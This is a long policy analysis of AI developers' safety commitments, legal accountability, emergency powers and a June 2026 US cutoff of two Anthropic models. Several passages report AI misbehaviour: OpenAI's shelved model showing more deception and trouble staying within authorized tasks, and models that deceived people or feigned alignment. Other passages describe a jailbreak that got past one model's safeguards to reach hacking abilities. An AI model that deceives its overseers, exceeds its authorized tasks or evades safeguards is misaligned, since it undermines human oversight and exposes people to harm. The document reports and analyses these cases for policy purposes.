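Anthropic revised this definition twice in five months. Some readers thought version 3 meant doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress. Cotra estimates that this is a much higher bar. In July Anthropic added that a constant rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

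On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached this conclusion from its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not from anything it had seen current models do. Anthropic did not name the future models or publish the forecasts. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the research was heading.

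Letting a company act on expectations makes sense when consequences arrive quickly. An acceleration shows up late in test scores, and Anthropic admitted to investors that it had recognized a past one only afterward. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a rate 1.97 times the earlier one, just short of double, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic could have waited for clearer data, but by then it might have been well past the threshold.

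The policy did oblige Anthropic to do several things at this point:

- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and misconduct by people or models
- complete ambitious research projects on security
- test systematically whether its models behave as intended
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them
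- report on this work, with a review by at least one outside expert body

Anthropic had already finished some of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its jailbreak goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties concerning biological weapons. As Karnofsky had hoped, the threshold therefore had some effect before anyone declared that it had been met.

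None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy requires a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In all other situations Anthropic decides for itself, and it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. These situations include a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most dangerous case.

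### Delays the companies chose

Three weeks after the filing, chief executive Dario Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

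Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, neither of the policy's conditions for requiring a delay seems to have been met, since Anthropic had no long lead and little sign that all its rivals were safe. The company chose to wait, which counts against the most cynical view of voluntary safety policies. It also went further than some close observers had expected. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's first filing that it would not slow down on its own. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, without showing anyone that the work is finished.

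A pause in releases does little about automated research, which happens inside the company. Amodei's other measure addresses this research more directly. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, the waits would take up about 15 percent of the time. Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

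OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like Karnofsky's scheme, because the company had a standard and withheld a model that failed it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but safety chief Saachi Jain said it fell short in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a September 2026 Reuters story, also reports more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

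But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether its rules forced it to hold the model back. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since few customers want an AI agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A better test of the company's commitment would be a model that was very useful both to paying customers and to someone building a weapon. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

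### When the tests can't settle it

Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would stop being useful as models improved. This has happened with biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that it is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

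Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If the model passed, the developer should assume that it might well have the dangerous capability, because no practical test could show otherwise. This rule would limit argument about what a result means. The tests would still take time, so developers would have to start them on early versions of a model or rely on forecasts.

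A developer can also treat an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. This works well when the safeguard is a manageable burden, and is most likely to fail when the safeguard is very burdensome. A long pause is much harder to carry out on an unclear result, because investors and employees will want better evidence before they give up a year of progress.

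### Rewriting the promise

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's financially disinterested trustees generally elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On most other matters, the founders control 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote. The trustees could appoint directors who would resist a weaker policy, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

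Some revision of these commitments is necessary. Anthropic's first policy called for full tests every three months, and the company found that this produced rushed work. In 2024, after finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months. If nobody could have changed the rule, Anthropic would have kept running worse tests. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company revised a commitment because it learned something or because it was no longer willing to keep it.

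Some critics have proposed "retroactive if-then commitments" to stop companies from moving their thresholds. Developers would act as though they had made their promises several years ago. For example, a developer in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done this, or come close. The critics therefore argue that developers should pause now, until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and companies have put them in place. They would count near misses too, because the aim is to act when a system looks potentially dangerous.

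The proposal is a useful reminder of how quickly people get used to things that would once have alarmed them. But nobody made the 2020 promise, so people who imagine it now can choose a condition that models have already met. They may also overlook what researchers have learned since 2020, for instance that a model can deceive people in a test long before it could do much damage.

It would be fairer to hold companies to promises they published. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the announcement of Anthropic's first policy, described the company as having "formally committed" to it. Under that policy, Anthropic would still have an obligation to the public to pause if its safeguards fell behind. But it would be hard to tell whether they had, because Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for its most capable models.

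### Rivals who promised nothing

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is strongest when the main danger is a careless rival, and weaker when a company's own next model might be dangerous, since a rival's recklessness doesn't make that model safer.

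Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that rivals respond to good examples. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by staying near the front, Anthropic also encourages others to build powerful AI faster. Recruits may also exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in.

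Competitive pressure may spread a practice like outside evaluation, which costs little and attracts staff. It seems less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that pauses can lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

### When is a promise credible?

If a company cares only about its own gain, it will keep a promise only if the chance that someone catches it breaking the promise, multiplied by the penalty, is at least as large as what it gains by breaking it:

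p × F ≥ G

Here p is the chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain.

In a hypothetical case, a company would gain $400 million by releasing a model two months before its safeguards are ready. If the chance of being caught is 20 percent, the total penalty, including fines, lost customers and employees who quit, has to be at least $2 billion to deter the release. If outside evaluators raise the chance to 80 percent, $500 million is enough. A maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference even if the company were certain to be caught.

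A company that can rewrite its promise can also avoid keeping it by withdrawing it. Everybody will know, but their reaction is the only penalty, so the promise is credible only if withdrawing it would also cost at least $400 million. Critics attacked Anthropic's new policy in February 2026, but the company still went public in November.

The formula leaves out conscience, which Anthropic's six-week delay suggests has some influence. It also assumes that the company will still exist to face the penalty. If breaking a promise led to a catastrophe, no later penalty could match the harm, so somebody would have to catch the company before it acted.

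### Who can check and who can punish

Outside evaluators make a company more likely to be caught if it breaks a commitment. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR says it was free to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. That freedom makes it harder for Anthropic to hide bad news, but readers still couldn't check the conclusion of METR's acceleration estimate because it was heavily redacted.

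In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction. METR's review of the August report came out 16 weeks after the date the report covered, which is nearly one doubling if time horizons double every four months. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days of receiving them, which would be an improvement.

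Evaluators can warn people, but they can't fine a company or stop it from training a model. California, New York and the EU have passed laws with some legal penalties.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
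| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and lets the state fine developers that don't follow their own. That turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic covers these legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. New York's law also requires large developers to publish a framework.

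The EU's code is voluntary, but it helps developers meet legally binding duties. Developers of the riskiest models who sign it agree to set out in advance which risks they would accept, and to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If the invented company had a turnover of $50 billion, the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. With an 80 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be as much as $1.2 billion, three times what the company would gain by breaking its promise. With a 20 percent chance, it would be at most $300 million, and the company would still profit. Large fines therefore deter companies only if evaluators are good at catching violations. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines for only four months.

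Congress may still override the state laws. Amodei wants a federal law to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He thinks states should remain free to go further in most areas, and companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the law.

Zinner found no announcement about Anthropic's threshold in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The statement appeared in a share prospectus, where American law makes companies liable for misleading investors. So far, that law may have done more than any other to inform the public about the threshold. Legislators could require companies to tell a regulator when they meet a safety threshold, so that the public wouldn't have to depend on a company's decision to sell stock to find out.

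## What do emergency powers cost in accountability?

An AI company that breaks a safety commitment may pay a fine months later. To stop the company the same day, a government usually needs an emergency power. Officials who use one give their reasons afterwards, when the decision may already be hard to undo.

About nine in ten national constitutions have rules for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016. A declaration usually moves power from the legislature and the courts to the executive, and lets the executive restrict some civil and political rights. How accountable the executive remains depends on who can start an emergency, who can end it, and whether it continues if nobody acts. The last of these matters a great deal because busy legislatures often do nothing.

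### Making each renewal harder

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman worried that every new attack would bring more repressive laws. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed letting the president declare an emergency and act alone for a week or two. The emergency would then end unless Congress voted to continue it. A simple majority could extend it for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

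In a chamber of 100 members who all vote, 50 opponents could end the emergency at the first vote, and 21 could end it after about six months. This "escalator" gives the government the benefit of the doubt while it knows little and has to move fast. Once the government has had time to collect evidence, it must convince much of the opposition too. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60 percent for any others.

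However, a high vote threshold protects people only if enough legislators are willing to defend them. The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the 2001 attacks, passed the Senate by 98 votes to one and would have cleared every step of the escalator. Ackerman would also have let the government detain people for a limited time without the usual grounds for suspicion. Cole (2004) objects to this on moral grounds in *The Priority of Morality*, and a large majority doesn't make it any fairer to the people detained.

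Vermeule (2011), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, also objects that if politicians panic as easily as Ackerman fears, they are unlikely to adopt the plan's rules or to respect them once frightened. That seems too pessimistic about rules that a legislature adopts when there is no emergency, but it explains why few legislatures have adopted them.

### Using ordinary laws

The political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino observed in 2004 that established democracies seldom use the emergency powers in their constitutions. Instead, their legislatures pass ordinary laws that give the executive special powers, often for a limited time. Britain's Coronavirus Act is an example. *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Houlihan and Underwood, 2021) treats this "legislative model" as one of the main legal bases for emergency measures, alongside constitutional emergency regimes.

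When a legislature grants emergency powers through an ordinary statute, it can choose exactly which powers to grant, courts can review them like any other law, and the constitution stays in force throughout. The main drawback is that a statute remains until somebody repeals it, whereas the old rules return automatically when a constitutional emergency ends. The sunset clauses and later reviews that the Lords committee wanted for urgent bills would help, provided renewing the law requires a real decision.

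### Trusting the executive

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Vermeule and another law professor, Eric Posner, argue that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in a crisis because it has better information and can act quickly and in secret. They think judges should intervene less than usual because they know less about an unfamiliar threat and a mistaken ruling may do more harm. They also reject the argument that judges are needed to keep others calm, since judges can panic too.

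This is hard to dispute in the first hours of an attack but much less convincing months later, especially if the executive can decide for itself when a crisis exists. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) gives the example of the National Energy Emergency, which President Trump declared on the first day of his second term because the United States supposedly produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews. Yet the administration was also trying to block wind power, and its hostility to renewable energy contributed to the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity in 2025. Diamond works for an environmental law group, but anyone would find it hard to reconcile declaring an energy shortage with blocking new supply.

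When courts defer to the executive, they assume it is acting in good faith. Diamond wants them to look harder when there are signs that it isn't, for instance by holding hearings on the evidence. Deferring also gives officials less reason to share the information that supposedly justifies deference. Judges can still resist, and *The Pandemic Constitution* (Abiri and Guidi, 2021) describes courts both deferring and resisting during Covid.

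### Breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, worries about what legal emergency powers do to the law. People get used to them, governments ask for stronger ones next time, and court rulings made during the crisis remain as precedents. Gross therefore suggests that officials who face a catastrophe and have no lawful way to prevent it should break the law, admit it openly, and seek the public's approval afterwards. The legislature might then protect them from punishment, or they might go to prison. Gross expects this uncertainty to make officials hesitate before breaking the law.

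At the start of the Civil War in 1861, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without Congress's authority and then asked Congress for approval, which it gave that August.

But the majority that approves is often not the group that suffered. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps. Congress supported the policy at the time and did not apologise until 1988. Like Hamilton's single executive, Gross's officials answer for a mistake only afterwards, which is too late if the damage is permanent. If voters nearly always forgive them, officials will learn that they have little to fear.

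### Do emergencies damage democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if a democracy had a 2 percent chance of eroding in an ordinary year, its chance in a year under emergency would be 3.5 percent.

The two political scientists explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), which gave an earlier estimate of 59 percent. They used ratings by more than 3,000 experts to identify 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They then compared periods with and without a declared emergency, allowing for differences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy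 went on to collapse 86 percent of the time.

This doesn't show that the emergencies caused the declines. A leader who wants to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency, and it's hard to infer that intention from statistics on wealth and inequality. A coup attempt or civil unrest can also damage democracy even if the government doesn't declare an emergency. In Turkey, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and the government jailed more than 40,000 people and closed independent media. Emergency decrees made this easier, but Erdoğan might have done the same without them.

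Natural disasters offer a useful comparison because leaders can't arrange them. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined emergencies in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies that governments declared over domestic events caused by people, but not with those they declared over natural disasters. The legal powers alone therefore probably don't cause most of the decline, or they would also cause it after floods. But governments may use narrower powers after a flood or give them up sooner, which could also explain the difference. Peltz found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

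Comparisons like these can also miss leaders who rule by decree without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute, for example, thinks a series of presidential orders in India amounted to an undeclared emergency. If researchers count that period as normal, they will underestimate the harm that emergency-style government does.

### How much the wording matters

*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that constitutional design affects when governments declare emergencies. Even governments that took power in a military coup seem to respond to constitutional limits. But *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. The rest were not necessarily justified, since governments can more easily stay within the law when the constitution is vague.

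There is little sign that broader emergency powers save lives, though that is why governments ask for them. Natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more extra powers, even after accounting for how many people each disaster affected. The link was strongest for the power to suspend basic rights. But the link was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which would be odd if the powers themselves caused the extra deaths. Perhaps countries that write such constitutions also tend to have governments that handle disasters badly.

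### Forty-seven emergencies at once

According to the journalist Becky Little, a US Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated national emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared during the bank failures of 1933. Congress ended them with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, POGO explains, a new emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and Congress could end it at any time by a vote the president couldn't veto. Congress was also supposed to review each emergency every six months.

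The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations since 1979. At least 47 were in force on 24 June 2026, and 24 of those were more than eleven years old. The oldest, from November 1979, concerns Iran. Another emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the government continued it afterwards.

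Many of these declarations support sanctions against foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, and Congress might well approve them if it had to vote. But Congress doesn't have to vote, because the president who holds the power also decides whether to extend it past the one-year limit.

Congress lost its easy way of ending emergencies in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto the decision. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two thirds of the votes in both chambers. If everyone votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can keep it going. Under Ackerman's escalator, 21 senators could end it.

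Congress has ended only one emergency on the Brennan Center for Justice's list, the Covid emergency, in April 2023. President Biden, who had already planned to end it a month later, signed the resolution.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that the Act has fast-track procedures that let a simple majority force a final vote. But a majority can also avoid voting, as House Republicans did in March 2025 with a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs. The rule suspended the countdown to a forced vote. On 11 February 2026 the House finally passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), a resolution to end the emergency used for tariffs on Canada. The libertarian Cato Institute pointed out that the resolution lacked the support to survive a veto.

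Later that month the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had relied on did not authorize the global tariffs, which had begun the previous April. The ruling ended the tariffs but not the underlying emergency, which Trump renewed in March. Courts can often decide whether a power exists, but they are much less willing to decide whether there is an emergency. According to Diamond, nearly 100 legal powers require only an emergency declaration.

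Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to begin restricting these powers. A June 2026 draft of the Article One Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would reverse the default by ending an emergency unless the president renewed it and Congress passed a law approving the renewal. A majority in either chamber could then stop an emergency by voting no or by not voting. The president could still veto the Article One Act itself.

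The Act might also create many new deadlines. If Congress had to renew 47 emergencies a year, or almost one a week, members would be tempted to approve them in batches without reading them. Moving the routine sanctions into permanent law would leave more time for the declarations that warrant debate.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law, but the president must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, during a long conflict with the opposition-controlled Assembly.

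| Time (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December, 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| Shortly before midnight | Soldiers begin landing at the Assembly by helicopter |
| 4 December, 1 a.m. | Members vote 190 to none to end martial law |
| 4:30 a.m. | Yoon announces that martial law will end, and the cabinet approves |

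The Assembly took two and a half hours to decide. Members already knew what the constitution allowed them to do, and the decree could not lawfully take that power away. The question was also simple, because members only had to say whether martial law should end, not agree on a policy or study evidence.

Members still had to reach the chamber. Police had blocked the gates, so some climbed the fence, while staff piled up furniture to keep soldiers out. Members were lucky that protesters gathered outside and that many of the soldiers did not try very hard. Members would have had much more trouble if Yoon had acted while most of them were far from Seoul.

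The required majority mattered too. The Assembly has 300 members, so it needed 151 votes. If the constitution had required two thirds of all members, the unanimous vote of 190 would have fallen ten short. Impeachment did require two thirds. The first attempt failed on 7 December, when most of Yoon's party refused to vote, but the Assembly succeeded a week later. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Holding him to account took four months, which was tolerable because martial law had ended after one night.

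### Preparing legislatures for an AI emergency

Most plans for AI emergencies assign the work to companies and the executive. Legislatures should prepare too, because an attack that used AI to shut down power or communications could prevent them from meeting just when the executive was claiming new powers.

In the United States, 35 state constitutions contain "continuity of government" provisions based on a federal template from the Cold War. These let the legislature keep the government working after a disaster, but legislatures have rarely used them, so courts have rarely interpreted them. The drafters had an enemy attack in mind. It is unclear whether the provisions would cover a cyberattack by an unknown group, or an AI system that nobody had ordered to attack. During Covid, many legislatures gained authority over emergencies at the expense of governors, which makes these gaps more important.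 Legislators could clarify what triggers the provisions, what they permit and how long the powers last, which would be far easier now than during a blackout.

A parliament also needs some way to meet. In *Should I Stay (Open) or Should I Close?*, Waismel-Manor and colleagues compared legislatures in 159 countries during the first wave of Covid and found no link between the severity of the outbreak and how far a legislature restricted its work. Legislatures in weak democracies were at greater risk of being restricted, so the danger to members' health may sometimes have been more of an excuse than a reason for the restrictions.

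Video meetings helped during Covid, but they would be a poor backup if networks were down or an attacker could imitate members' faces and voices. In war, Sweden can instead replace its full parliament of 349 with the speaker and 50 other members. A small group is easier to bring together, but it is also easier to pressure and includes fewer people who might know something important. So its decisions should probably lapse unless the full parliament confirms them once it can meet.

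Legislators could also settle in advance what they would vote on. An emergency order might last seven days and then end unless a majority approved another seven. Whether to extend the order is nearly as simple a question as the one in Seoul, but it would be harder to answer well. The Korean legislators could see the soldiers outside, while members voting on an AI emergency might have only the executive's word that the danger was real, unless they had their own technical advisers with access to the evidence.

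## What happens when a government can switch off an AI model at once?

In June 2026 the US government cut off two AI models for users everywhere, about a day after it heard that one of them might be unsafe. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. It acted without declaring an emergency or using a law written for AI, and most of the deliberation came after the cutoff.

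Anthropic built both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on one underlying system that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Fable was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that would use it to protect software.

### Eighteen days in June

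| June 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2nd | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government review of new models |
| Tuesday 9th | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| Thursday 11th | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers have got past Fable's safeguards |
| Friday 12th, early afternoon | Officials press Anthropic by phone to withdraw the models |
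| Friday 12th, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reaches Anthropic |
| Friday 12th, about 10 p.m. | Users everywhere lose access to both models |
| Friday 26th | The Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos again |
| Tuesday 30th | The department withdraws the controls, and access returns the next day |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It would let developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified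 test to decide which models qualified.

Fable came out only a week into the 60 days, so nobody had agreed what to do if someone found a flaw in a model's safeguards. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected to the release.

### Two accounts of one Friday

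David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the safeguards that kept Fable's users from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said the government imposed the export controls reluctantly, and that he denied any link to its earlier disputes with Anthropic.

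Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official who described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and thought they had proof. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies had also called the administration. Anthropic had itself warned that models like Mythos were too dangerous to give to everyone, so officials were baffled that it wouldn't take one down.

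People close to Anthropic, however, say officials gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models, offered no details of the threat and never asked it to cooperate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't explain the security concern either. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws. As far as it could tell, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its faults, which defenders do every day.

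Anthropic also argued that because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop all new releases. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report's contents.

Both sides agree that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Amodei did not promise to withdraw it. They disagree about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including one from China, and found that all of them could produce the report's one attack demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before the company improved them.

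This evidence favours Anthropic's account, but it comes from Anthropic, and even strong safeguards can have a flaw. The government has not published its own evidence. Some officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says they never mentioned this when discussing the jailbreak.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department normally controls a technology by making a public rule after inviting comments. It can act much more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

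Lutnick's letter covered far more people. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to a foreign national anywhere, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the letter also applied to foreign users in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

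Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. This rule is an odd basis for the ban, which also covers people from countries such as Canada and Denmark.

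The main dispute is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. A user in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on a server. The department itself said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

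Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that access to a model may slowly give the technology away, because a foreign developer can ask it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, which is known as distillation. But the rules already deal with a similar risk. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

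Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. The model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking some answers, but it is a weaker reason to block every answer, including help with a tax form, unless the filters are too poor for a narrower block to work. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

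No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada who used Fable, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, while even the quick temporary order that Anthropic won against the Pentagon in March took 17 days. A short shutdown can easily end before a judge rules on it, which leaves the department free to try the same thing again.

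### Who deliberated, and when

Before officials acted, several of the most senior met on Friday morning, and about half a dozen took part in three calls with Amodei. But they heard mainly from companies that had found fault with Fable and from its developer. The organisations that relied on Mythos to find flaws in their own systems had no say, nor did Congress or the allied governments whose banks and networks lost the same protection.

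The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally review export licences, didn't have to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place and that the law required none. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". But when members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, as S&P Global (2026) reported. If CAISI found a serious danger before the letter went out, that finding would be hard to reconcile with the opinion of the safeguards that Anthropic attributes to CAISI.

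The public learned what the letter said because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The letter gave no reasons for the restrictions and set no end date. Anthropic could sue or apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement, but it chose to negotiate.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, who could restore access and on what criteria. A hearing before the decision would have raised these questions. The members asked for answers by 26 June, two weeks after the models went offline.

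The partial clearance that day gave Lutnick even more discretion. It let organisations on an attached list use Mythos, but he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos had to wait.

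The 18 days did change some things. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score a jailbreak. The score would depend on

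- how much the jailbreak lets attackers do that existing tools don't
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it.

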